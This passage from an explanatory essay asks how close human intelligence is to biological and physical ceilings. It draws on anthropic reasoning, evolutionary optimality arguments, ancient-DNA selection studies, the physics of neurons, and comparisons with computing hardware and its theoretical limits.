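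*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) shows that an absurd conclusion can pass Bostrom's test. Solipsism is the idea that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. Suppose you give it a probability of one in a billion. If 10^11 people are real, the chance that a randomly chosen one is you is 1 in 10^11, whereas if solipsism is true, the chance is 1. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by 10^11, which raises its probability to 99%. Lacki estimates that an average life in human history has contained about three million moments long enough to notice that one exists, so if you sample moments instead of people, the odds that only your present moment is real are multiplied by another three million.

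The result holds whether the class is all observers, all vertebrates or just the people alive today. It fails only for a class containing little more than you at this instant. Bostrom could reply that no reasonable person would choose a class that leads to solipsism, but ruling out such classes would leave only very narrow ones, under which being human is no evidence about smarter minds. So an inference can pass his test and still be unsound, though failing the test does show that a conclusion depends on a choice nobody has justified.

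Lacki thinks it is a mistake to treat "I am this observer" like the result of drawing a ball from an urn. Suppose fish outnumber the eight billion living humans by a hundred to one, and we want to know whether fish are conscious. Our being human would count against conscious fish, the way a drawn ball can count against a hypothesis about an urn's contents, only if their consciousness reduced the number of conscious humans from eight billion to about 80 million. But there are eight billion conscious humans whether or not fish are conscious. Similarly, smarter minds don't reduce the number of humans who have lived so far. Lacki would not let beliefs about which observer one is change beliefs about what the universe contains, so on his view being human is no evidence about smarter minds.

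### Doing without a class

Neal reaches the same answer with a method that needs no reference class. Under *full non-indexical conditioning*, your evidence is that someone exists with exactly your memories, even the trivial ones, but not that this person is you.

His example is an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally probable. Each subject flips a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that somebody recorded that sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one. But you also have all your other memories, and each extra subject is another chance for someone with exactly your memories to take part, so 20 subjects should become 20 times as probable as one. The probability of n subjects is then n/210, which runs from 0.5% for one to 9.5% for twenty. The ordinary reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit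 you gives the same result.

The same reasoning applies to smarter minds. Each of the 10^11 humans has a tiny chance of having your memories, and that chance is the same whether or not smarter minds also exist. The smarter minds would not have your memories, so their existence doesn't change the probability that someone does. Both hypotheses therefore stay at 50%.

Neal also argues against combining SSA with a narrow class, on the grounds that people who share all their information should agree. Suppose that on one theory there are 100 humans and 100 smarter machines, and on another there are 100 humans and 10,000 machines. On both theories every human has a machine companion, and the two tell each other everything. A human whose class is humans therefore learns nothing from having a companion, and gives each theory 50%. A machine whose class is machines reasons that only one machine in a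 hundred would have a companion on the second theory, and gives the first theory 99%. The human and the machine would agree on 98% for the first theory if both used a class that contains humans and machines, and on 50% if both used Neal's method.

This is a strong reason not to reach the answer "no evidence" just by declaring that the reference class is humans. But Neal's method has problems too. As the previous section explained, people who use it can become almost sure that the galaxy is full of life merely because they exist. The method also requires a universe small enough that nobody else has your exact memories. Neal estimates that the number of possible sets of human memories has about 30 billion digits, while the observable universe would contain at most about 10^42 observers even if every star had an inhabited planet. The method therefore still works in an enormous universe, but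 it fails in an infinite one because someone would have your memories on almost any hypothesis, so you could no longer use them to tell the hypotheses apart.

### Garrett's widest class

In *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, Garrett (2018) goes to the other extreme and uses a reference class that contains everything. He assumes that a powerful enough computer could simulate the whole universe, and concludes that everything in it, from salamanders to mathematical theorems, is some form of information. He argues that we exist as observers rather than as some other form because observers are by far the most numerous. They can absorb other pieces of information, and N pieces allow 2^N selections, so ten facts allow 1,024 possible observers who each know a different selection of them. Garrett leaves out combinations that create no new structure, but he thinks enough remain for observers to outnumber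 everything else.

What this implies about human intelligence depends on whether the total amount of information is finite. If it is, Garrett says, then as typical observers "we should already be asymptotically approaching everything that can be known". If it is infinite, observers a thousand times as complex as humans would vastly outnumber us, others a thousand times as complex again would outnumber them, and so on without end, so no level of complexity would be typical. Garrett suggests that the typical observer would then be one that grows forever and so always finds itself near the beginning of its growth.

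Humans don't seem to be like that, since the complexity of what a person can learn levels off in adulthood. Garrett concludes that if this never changed, either information is finite and "we are close to saturating what is possible", or information is infinite and his hypothesis is wrong. But he expects it to change, and thinks people could build artificial intelligence that keeps improving far past the human level. If it stalled permanently near our level, he would count that as possible evidence of saturation.

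The claim that we are near saturation therefore holds only if the hypothesis is true, information is finite and the levelling off is permanent. Garrett must also assume that no vast set of structures is too complex for any physical observer to absorb, because such structures could outnumber the observers. He calls this a simplifying assumption and has no independent evidence for it. His argument again relies on self-sampling, and few people would accept a reference class that includes theorems, especially if they already hesitate to include fish.

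### How often evolution reaches a limit

Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that self-sampling isn't specific to observers. Suppose you have a green ball and know that three green balls came from one group and five thousand from another. You would reason about the ball the same way Leslie's emerald owners reason about themselves. The difficulty in both cases is that we aren't told how the ball or the owner was selected. When we compare intelligence with other evolved traits, we can at least check why each trait was included in the comparison.

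Eyesight is the best-known example of a trait near its physical limit. A photon is the smallest amount of light, and rod cells, the eye's receptors for dim light, respond to single photons. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a single-photon source and found that people could detect one photon arriving at the eye significantly more often than chance. According to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, the eye compares well with the best artificial detectors.

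The whole visual system is further from the limit than its best component. Detecting single photons at a rate better than chance is much easier than detecting every one. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* reports that the retina gives up some sensitivity to single photons to signal contrast more faithfully. Similarly, individual neurons could be close to the best possible even if the brain as a whole is not.

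*E. coli* finds food by sensing whether chemicals are becoming more concentrated as it swims. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) measured the signals inside single cells and found that in shallow gradients, where the concentration changes slowly with distance, a typical cell captured at most about 1% of the information that arriving molecules carry. Random fluctuations in the cell's own chemistry obscured the rest. Biologists had long thought that bacteria were also near the physical limit. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a cell could sense these changes, given that molecules reach it at random, and argued that bacteria come close to that accuracy.

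Mattingly and colleagues had found earlier that the same bacteria, *E. coli*, climb gradients almost as fast as the little information they capture allows. Whether *E. coli* is near a limit therefore depends on whether we measure how much it senses or how well it acts on what it senses. It may also have little need to sense more. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reports that in simulations, an ideal cell using all the available information climbed only a few times faster.

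Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, come closest to giving a real base rate, because biologists have measured so many. An enzyme cannot work faster than it meets the molecules it acts on, which limits its efficiency to about 10^8 to 10^10 per molar per second. A few enzymes, now standard textbook examples, nearly reach this limit. *The moderately efficient enzyme*, by Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, collected values for several thousand enzymes and found an average of only about 10^5. BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes* gives a median of about the same value, so at least half of the measured enzymes are far below the limit.

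Animals' speed, strength and carrying capacity are much further from what physics allows. A cheetah runs at about 100 km/h, while a jet-powered car reached 1,228 km/h in 1997 and light travels at about a billion km/h. Animal muscle pulls with roughly 30 newtons per square centimetre, and an ordinary hydraulic piston can push with more than 60 times that. The largest mining trucks carry about 450 tonnes, about 75 times the weight of an African elephant.

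| Trait | Measured value | Physical limit | Fraction of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest signal a rod cell detects | 1 photon | 1 photon | All of it |
| Information *E. coli* captures in a shallow gradient | About 1% of what arrives | 100% | 1/100 |
| Efficiency of a typical enzyme | 10^5 | 10^8 to 10^10 | 1/1,000 to 1/100,000 |
| Speed of a cheetah | 100 km/h | 10^9 km/h | 1/10,000,000 |

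This list probably overstates how often evolution comes close to a physical limit. *E. coli* is on it because people believed it was near the limit, and the best enzymes are famous because they are unusual. The list is too short and selective to yield a percentage, but it suggests that most traits don't come close to a physical limit.

### Which traits intelligence resembles

The traits near their physical limits tend to involve simple tasks that a single cell or molecule performs. Intelligence depends on billions of cells and needs a lot of energy, which makes it more like running than detecting a photon. So I would start from the less efficient traits when judging how close humans are to the physical ceiling on intelligence, and I would want strong evidence before believing they are near it.

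Someone who believes in universality could reasonably choose a different reference class. If every mind past some threshold can understand anything that can be understood, then understanding is like the sensitivity of a rod cell, which already responds to a single photon and has no smaller amount of light left to detect. Speed of thought and memory would still be like the cheetah's speed, with much room for improvement. People who compare intelligence with different traits may therefore disagree about what intelligence is, rather than about how good evolution is at improving things.

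They may also disagree about how much a better brain would have helped our ancestors. Enzymes have had billions of years to improve, so lack of time cannot be the only reason most of them fall short. Many are probably already fast enough that a faster version would barely help the cell. Miles thinks human brains are in the same position because we now rely on culture instead. If he is right, evolution could have stopped improving our intelligence well below the limits set by biology or physics.

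The limits in the table come from physics, so none of these comparisons shows how close humans are to the biological ceiling. A cheetah reaches only a ten-millionth of the speed of light, but it may run nearly as fast as any animal with muscles and bones could. Human brains could likewise be far from the physical ceiling and still be close to the best that neurons can do.

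## How close evolution has brought the human brain to its biological limit

The best argument for thinking that humans are near the biological limit is that any small change to the brain that could have made everyone much more intelligent should have spread long ago. Natural selection has been improving brains for more than 500 million years, and cleverer people probably had an advantage in finding food, avoiding danger and winning allies.

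Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, turned the argument into a rule for people trying to raise intelligence with surgery or drugs: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name refers to the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which an operation makes briefly brilliant before it declines and dies. Yudkowsky reasons that the brain expanded recently, so its newest mechanisms should not yet depend on one another in ways that make further change difficult. If a simple mutation could still greatly increase intelligence, only harmful side effects could have stopped it from spreading.

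Some rough population genetics shows why the words "simple" and "major" both matter. Suppose our ancestors numbered about 10,000 at any time, and so carried 20,000 copies of the genome. If a particular one-letter mutation appears in four of every billion copies per generation, it arises about once every 12,500 generations, or 20 times in the 250,000 or so generations since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Even useful mutations usually disappear by chance, because their first few carriers may happen to leave no children. A mutation that raises the number of surviving children by a small fraction s spreads with a probability of only about 2s.

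| Advantage in surviving children | Chance that one occurrence spreads | Chance that at least one of 20 spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 98% |

A one-letter change to human DNA with a very large advantage would almost certainly have spread by now, but many changes with small advantages would not have. If an improvement needs several particular mutations at once, and each is useless alone, evolution may never have produced it.

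Yudkowsky doesn't treat the law as absolute. Some evolutionary disadvantages are tolerable, and what benefits genes may not benefit the people who carry them. Designers could also combine changes that are harmful separately but compensate for one another. Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *Re: improvement via evolution* (2002) adds the word "probably" to the law. *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), also by Yudkowsky, quotes an exchange in which Michael Bowling points out that the law doesn't limit how large an increase in intelligence can be, and implies only that the increase would be bad for the person's genes.

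A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *intelligence is highly beneficial in any environment* objects that Algernon's law would also rule out cars, penicillin and writing, which improve on evolved abilities too. This is a good objection to a version of the law that leaves out "simple", but a car is not a simple change that a small mutation could have produced. mariven writes in *What is Algernon's Law?* that the law is frustrating to discuss because people hold both strict and loose versions of it. The loose version, that large and easy gains probably have hidden drawbacks, is much easier to defend than the claim that nobody can improve the brain.

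### What extra ability might cost

If Algernon's law is right, attempts to improve the brain should often fail or have side effects. Drugs that sharpen attention fit this prediction fairly well. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, has improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in people with higher ones. Amphetamines have helped low scorers on a word-association task and made high scorers worse. As the dose of such a drug rises, performance often improves up to a point and then falls.

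A simple model shows why too much focus can be as bad as too little. Suppose someone is picking berries. Every ten minutes at a bush, they pick half of what is left, and the walk to the next bush takes ten minutes. If they stay at each bush for t minutes, the fraction of a bush they pick per minute, including the walk, is

(1 − 2^(−t/10)) / (t + 10)

The harvest rate is highest, at 2.6% of a bush per minute, when a picker stays at each bush for about 14 minutes. An impatient picker who leaves after 5 minutes gets 2.0%. If a drug made both pickers stay twice as long, the impatient picker's harvest would rise by 28%, while the other's would fall by 13%. The same thing can happen to someone deciding when to give up on one approach to a hard problem and try another.

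The model explains the drug results well, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. A berry picker can stay at a bush for too long or too short a time, but would pick more berries with faster hands in either case. Similarly, people may be able to have too much or too little persistence, even if more memory or better reasoning would always help.

An improvement in one ability sometimes comes with a loss in another. Caffeine increases alertness, but high doses can cause anxiety and make fine movements less steady. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble remembering faces, because a face looked new to him each time its expression changed. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) mentions the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories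 and which were also more sensitive to pain.

These cases are unusual. People who score higher on one mental test tend to score higher on others, which would not happen if more of one mental ability usually meant less of another. So if something has stopped people from evolving greater general intelligence, the main drawback was probably outside the mind, such as a need for more food or more difficult childbirth.

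### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and colleagues propose asking why humans have not already evolved a supposed improvement if it would be beneficial. They call this question the *evolutionary optimality challenge* and suggest three kinds of answer. The first is *altered trade-offs*, where the change would have harmed our ancestors but is worth making now because conditions are different. The second is *evolutionary incapacity*, where the change would have helped our ancestors, but natural selection couldn't produce it or hasn't had time. The third is *value discordance*, where the change is bad for reproduction but good for something people care about more.

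If no answer fits, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, because the change probably has an unnoticed drawback. If an answer does fit, the change could still fail for ordinary medical reasons, but the fact that it did not evolve is no longer a reason to expect failure.

Brain size is their main example. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. Our ancestors often had too little food, so a larger brain would have left less energy for other organs or forced them to spend more time finding food. Suppose an adult uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, of which the brain uses 300. A brain 10% larger would need about 30 more kilocalories, which is less than half a slice of bread. That might have mattered when food was scarce, but it hardly matters to someone with plenty to eat.

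Childbirth also limited the size of the brain. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright restricts how wide the pelvis can be. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and grown more afterwards, but they would have been helpless for longer, which was much more dangerous in the past than it is now. Caesarean section lets surgeons deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal.

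Altered trade-offs are therefore a good answer for brain size, because food is now plentiful in many countries and large heads are less dangerous at birth. Evolutionary incapacity is a weaker answer, since evolution has already enlarged brains in our lineage about fourfold. Value discordance may also apply, because many parents would accept a longer childhood or fewer grandchildren for a cleverer child.

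It is less clear how much a larger brain would help. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, at the high end of published estimates. If the correlation were entirely causal, a brain one standard deviation larger would add 6 IQ points on average (0.4 × 15). The true gain is probably smaller, because other factors, such as good childhood nutrition, could increase both brain size and test scores.

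The case for improving particular abilities may be stronger. Bostrom and colleagues note that reading and formal mathematics are too recent for evolution to have selected much for them specifically. It would be surprising if a brain that evolved for other tasks were close to the best possible at algebra. They suggest that fairly minor changes might greatly improve such abilities, perhaps by using some of the cortex that now handles smell or navigation.

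### What evolution could not supply

Some improvements were never available to natural selection. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips to assist neurons, however useful they might have been. Evolution also gets stuck at local maxima, and their example is the appendix, which people might be better off without. People with smaller appendices are more likely to get appendicitis, so selection may be unable to get rid of the organ by shrinking it a little at a time, but a genetic engineer would not have to work in small steps.

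Evolution can also be slow. If a variant raises fitness by a fraction s, the ratio of people with it to people without it grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. To get from one person in 10,000 to half the population, this ratio has to grow about 10,000-fold. With s at 0.1%, that takes

ln(10,000) / ln(1.001) ≈ 9,200 generations

or about 230,000 years. Many slightly beneficial variants could therefore still be rare, especially if conditions changed before they had time to spread.

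Iodine is a different kind of example because it is a chemical element, which no mutation could enable the body to make. The thyroid needs iodine to produce hormones essential for a baby's developing brain, and severe deficiency during pregnancy can cause permanent intellectual disability. In regions with little iodine in the soil, including many mountainous areas, people who ate only local food often couldn't get enough. Adding iodine to salt is a cheap solution.

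Bostrom and colleagues warn that this kind of answer works only if evolution had no other way to produce the same benefit. Selection could have favoured a thyroid that makes better use of scarce iodine, but no thyroid can work without any. The more important reservation is that iodised salt allows normal development and doesn't raise a well-nourished brain above the healthy range. Its benefits show that a whole population can fall well short of what its genes allow, but not how much room well-nourished people have to improve.

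### The best brain for reproduction

Natural selection favours the level of intelligence that leaves the most descendants, which need not be the highest level possible. Let x be intelligence on some scale. Suppose its benefits to reproduction are 20x − x², so that each extra unit helps less than the last, and that each unit costs c in food and difficult births. Reproductive success is then

W(x) = 20x − x² − cx

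and it is highest at x = (20 − c)/2. If c is 8, selection stops at an intelligence of 6. If food becomes plentiful and births become safer, so that c falls to 2, the best level rises to 9. Even if intelligence costs nothing, selection stops at 10, because beyond that point being cleverer no longer leads to more descendants. The formula contains nothing about what neurons can do, so the biological ceiling could be 11 or 100.

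A net evolutionary disadvantage can also be small. With c at 8, reproductive success peaks at 36 when intelligence is 6 and falls to 35 when intelligence is 7, a loss of less than 3%. Over thousands of generations, a loss that size would be enough to keep average intelligence near 6, but a person might gladly accept it in return for being more intelligent.

Even the evolutionary ceiling on intelligence may be higher than the level that was best for our ancestors. A species with more reliable food and easier births would have a lower c, and selection could raise its intelligence further. Algernon's law therefore shows, at most, that our ancestors' intelligence was close to the best level for reproduction in their circumstances.

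### Whether selection was still raising intelligence

If human intelligence had settled at the level best for reproduction, gene variants that affect it should show no overall trend over time. Geneticists can look for trends with a *polygenic score*, which adds up the variants in a person's genome, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people alive today.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether the date when people lived helped predict how common each genetic variant was, after allowing for how closely the people were related. The average genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, give or take 0.12. The score for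 years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has since been close to zero.

These figures are in standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. If a score has a correlation of 0.3 with IQ test results, a rise of 0.74 in the score predicts a rise of about 3.3 IQ points (0.74 × 0.3 × 15). The true genetic change could be larger, because scores miss many relevant variants, or it could be zero if the variants had different effects in the past. A rise of 3.3 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations, in 10,000 years would still be fast, since brain size at Gingerich's long-run rate rose by only about 0.04 standard deviations per 10,000 years.

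Migration can look like selection, because newcomers bring their own gene variants. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024), which used more than 1,600 ancient genomes, links the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to different amounts of ancestry from the Eurasian steppe, not to selection. Akbari and colleagues seem to have handled this problem fairly well. Their score for height showed an extremely strong trend before they corrected for ancestry and no significant trend afterwards. They also found a rise in the schooling score when they used associations measured in East Asians, whose population history could not have produced the same bias. Associations measured within families gave a weaker result in the same direction.

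It is harder to know what a modern score means for someone who lived 8,000 years ago. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves and only mark nearby variants that do. The anthropologist John Hawks explains in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that these associations differ between populations, including past ones, so a score that is easy to calculate can still be a poor guide to what ancient people were like.

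Selection may also have acted on something other than intelligence. The variants that raise the schooling, income and intelligence scores overlap heavily with variants that reduce traits related to type 2 diabetes, so a change in diet could have favoured them. Akbari and colleagues couldn't tell whether selection acted more on the cognitive or the non-cognitive part of the schooling score, and they found no trend in variants associated with brain volume. If people did become cleverer in this period, larger brains were probably not the main reason.

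Other studies have found less selection or looked at different traits. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) examined 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions and found only 31 clear cases of selection on particular parts of the genome, 24 of them in Europe. It didn't test cognitive traits, and it leaves open how accurately researchers can detect weaker selection. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia* (Barton, Rohland and colleagues) tested 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. According to Hawks, it identified about 40 variants under selection, compared with more than 400 in the larger western sample. The evidence about cognitive scores therefore comes mainly from one part of the world.

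In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) divided a genetic score for cognitive performance into two parts, one from regions that changed very quickly after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees, and one from the rest of the genome. The fast-changing regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome, but among 350 children their variants predicted the ability to repeat spoken sentences about as well as the rest of the genome did. Among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, the score from the rest of the genome rose, while the score from the fast-changing regions stayed flat for almost 20,000 years.

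Casten and colleagues suggest that childbirth kept the language-linked score from rising. In a large group of present-day children, those with higher scores in these regions tended to do better on cognitive tests but also to have had more birth complications. If this explanation is right, the birth canal was still limiting the evolution of language ability until recently, and caesarean section has changed the trade-off. But the analysis searched for the most strongly related combinations of measures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* (2025) also found no overall selection on 104 variants associated with dyslexia over the past 15,000 years. A flat score might mean that costs and benefits were balanced, or only that the score measures very little in ancient people.

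If the rising scores reflect intelligence, they count against Miles's claim that culture ended selection for cleverer brains, because the scores rose while people were farming and building towns. They also suggest that the human brain had not reached a fixed optimum by the time farming began. But they are little evidence of how high intelligence could go, because the average can rise when variants that some people already carried become more common, without anyone becoming cleverer than the cleverest people before. The levelling off 2,000 years ago doesn't show that intelligence had reached a ceiling either, since the traits that helped people leave more children may have changed. In Iceland, for example, selection lowered the schooling score during the last century.

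### Speed, space and energy in larger brains

The physics of neurons is better evidence about the biological ceiling, because it would also constrain a brain that someone designed. The simplest way to make a brain more powerful is to add neurons, but a larger brain needs longer connections. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called *axons*. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. An axon twice as long would therefore have to be four times as wide to deliver signals in the same time. It would use eight times as much energy and take up 32 times as much space (4² × 2).

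Myelin, a fatty layer that insulates many long axons, makes the problem less severe, because signal speed in an insulated axon increases roughly in proportion to the axon's width. If the human brain doubled in volume and had twice as many neurons, it would be about 26% wider. To prevent delays, each long axon would have to be 26% wider as well as 26% longer, so it would take up twice as much space (1.26³ ≈ 2). With twice as many axons, the wiring would need four times as much space in a brain only twice as large. If the axons stayed the same width, the wiring would need 2.5 times as much space, and signals between distant areas would take 26% longer.

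In species with larger brains, wiring takes up a greater share of the volume, and axons are thicker but not thick enough to prevent delays. Neurons form specialised groups with many connections within each group and few between groups, which saves a great deal of wiring. Linking every pair of neurons would take 4,950 connections for 100 neurons and about 50 million for 10,000. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that the many specialised areas of large brains are mostly a way of coping with this problem and don't show that the animal is smarter.

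Connections use much of the brain's energy as well as its space. Communication between neurons uses about 80% of the energy in the human cortex. Even if food were unlimited, a designer who added neurons would have to supply them with energy and remove the extra heat.

Some of these drawbacks depend on the kind of neurons an animal has. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so the neurons are less densely packed. In primates, neurons are nearly the same size in large brains as in small ones. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons, but a rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only about 60% more. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human. Someone who had studied only rodents might have thought a brain like ours was impossible, which is a reason to be careful about treating the limits of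 known brains as the limits of all brains.

### Noise in smaller neurons

Another way to fit in more neurons is to make them smaller, but small neurons are unreliable. A neuron produces its signals with *ion channels*, proteins in its surface that open and close to let charged atoms through. Heat makes the channels flicker open and shut at random, so a neuron relies on the combined effect of many of them. If each channel is open half the time, the fraction of N channels that are open at any moment typically varies by

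1 / (2√N)

The ion channels in an axon open and close at random. If each is open half the time, independently of the others, the share open at any moment has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 channels and 0.5 with 10,000. A thinner axon has room for fewer channels, so its signals are noisier.

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become unusable at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because at that size a single ion channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Channels that were harder to open would cause fewer false signals but use more energy. Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit.

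| Limit | What it applies to | What could ease it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width of the birth canal | Humans and other animals with large-headed babies | Caesarean section, or more growth after birth |
| Scarce food | Animals that often go hungry | A reliable food supply |
| Neurons that grow with the brain | Most mammals, but hardly primates | Neurons like those of primates |
| Slow signals in thin axons | Any brain made of neurons | Myelin, or fewer long-distance steps |
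| Space for wiring | Any large brain | Specialised groups with few links between them |
| Noise in ion channels | Any neurons that signal with ion channels | More channels, or channels that take more energy to open |

The first two limits in the table are better explanations of why our ancestors' brains stopped growing than of what neurons could achieve. Noise is the firmest limit on neural tissue, and it would apply equally to an octopus, a person and a designed brain made of ordinary neurons. It limits how thin an axon can be, but a brain's intelligence also depends on how its neurons are connected.

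The arrangement of neurons may matter a lot. Everyone's neurons are subject to the same physics, yet some people are far more intelligent than others. Scientific American describes a 2009 brain-imaging study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, which found that people with higher IQs tended to have shorter paths between brain areas, with fewer stops on the way. Another team studied 29 people and found that those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. These small studies found only correlations, so they don't prove that shorter paths make people more intelligent, but they suggest how some brains could be more capable than others without having better neurons.

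The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gives a reason to think that the arrangement may also be near its best. Bees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different-looking brains, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and remembering events share the same basic layout. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. However, many animals have needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and only one living species does it well, so there is no similar agreement between lineages to suggest that human reasoning has reached its best form. The shared layout could also be a local maximum, better than similar layouts but not the best possible.

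Laughlin expects diminishing returns, with each addition to the brain requiring more resources and helping less. He doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. In the doubled brain, signals between distant areas would take 26% longer if the axons stayed the same width, but there would be twice as many neurons. The delay is a serious drawback, but it wouldn't obviously stop such a brain from being cleverer than ours. The physics of neurons therefore allows moderate improvement but makes it unlikely that brains could become vastly more intelligent just by growing larger. It is still unknown how much could be gained by connecting the same number of neurons differently.

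## Minds not made of neurons

Noisy ion channels and bulky wiring limit only minds made of neurons. A mind built from something else would be limited only by the physical ceiling, and a comparison of hardware suggests that this ceiling is very far above us. But better hardware may help less than the comparison suggests, either because hard problems are intractable for any computer or because people can already understand everything that can be understood.

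### Brains and electronic hardware

The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Optical fibres carry them at about 200 million metres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light. A neuron can fire a few hundred times a second, while a transistor in an ordinary processor can switch several billion times.

| Property | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 m/s | About 200,000,000 m/s in optical fibre |
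| Switching rate | A few hundred per second | Several billion per second |
| Size | About 1.4 litres | As large as a building, or several |
| Power | About 15 watts | Up to a billion watts in a large data centre |
| Passing on a skill | Years of teaching | The time it takes to copy a file |

Computers don't necessarily think ten million times as fast as people, because a brain has roughly 10^14 connections working at once, and a computer that imitated one would have to perform a huge number of operations for each moment of thought. But engineers can add processors to a computer, while the skull leaves little room to add to a brain. A data centre that draws a billion watts uses as much power as about 70 million brains.

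Faster signals also allow a larger mind. A signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could be as well coordinated as a brain. However, a machine that ran faster would have to be smaller to keep the same coordination. If it ran a million times as fast as a brain, it could be only 30 centimetres wide.

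*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, lists other advantages that grow with computing power. Current systems can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Copying an AI system also copies everything it has learned. If it takes 30 years to train a surgeon, training a thousand takes 30,000 years of study in total, but an AI surgeon could be trained once and then copied. The copies can also work on different tasks and then pool what they have learned.

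Brains may have some advantages too. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which uses continuously varying quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle need less energy. They also describe N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data might never learn to form such models because it might not need them. This is a possible weakness of particular machines, though, and designers could narrow a machine's communication channel if that helped.

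### The energy cost of computation

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Before a computer resets a bit, the bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in only one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that runs on 15 watts therefore has enough energy to erase at most

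15 / (3 × 10^−21) = 5 × 10^21 bits per second

For comparison, if each of the brain's 10^14 connections passes one signal a second, and each signal counts as one erased bit, the brain would use about 50 million times the minimum energy. A signal may be equivalent to erasing many bits, but even at a thousand bits per signal, the brain would use 50,000 times the minimum.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so a computer in deep space could erase about a hundred times as many bits with the same energy. In principle, a computer whose steps could all be run backwards would never have to erase anything and could avoid this energy use altogether. Fast and reliable components, however, need more than the minimum. The calculation shows that physics allows far more computation per watt than a brain performs, but nobody knows how to build a machine that comes close to the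 limit.

Genewein and colleagues mention other physical limits, including Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, which is about 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram of matter. This is so far beyond any known machine that we can learn almost nothing from it about what anyone could build. They also warn that we can't tell from such limits whether a machine could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing.

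### Problems that defeat faster hardware

A mind with a million times as much computing power might not be able to solve much harder problems. Suppose a dinner host wants a guest list that satisfies every one of a set of rules, each naming three people, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". This is an example of *3-SAT*, a standard problem in computer science. With 30 possible guests, there are about a billion lists to check. Each extra guest doubles the number, so a computer a million times as fast could check every list for only about 20 more guests in the same time.

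The post *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests in its discussion that the brain's algorithms may already be roughly *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other algorithm could save time, memory or data without using more of one of the others. If so, machines would still gain from better hardware, but they could not keep redesigning themselves to get much more intelligence out of the same resources.

For example, the author says that any program for satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case, unless P equals NP. P equals NP if every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means the time needed for a problem of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

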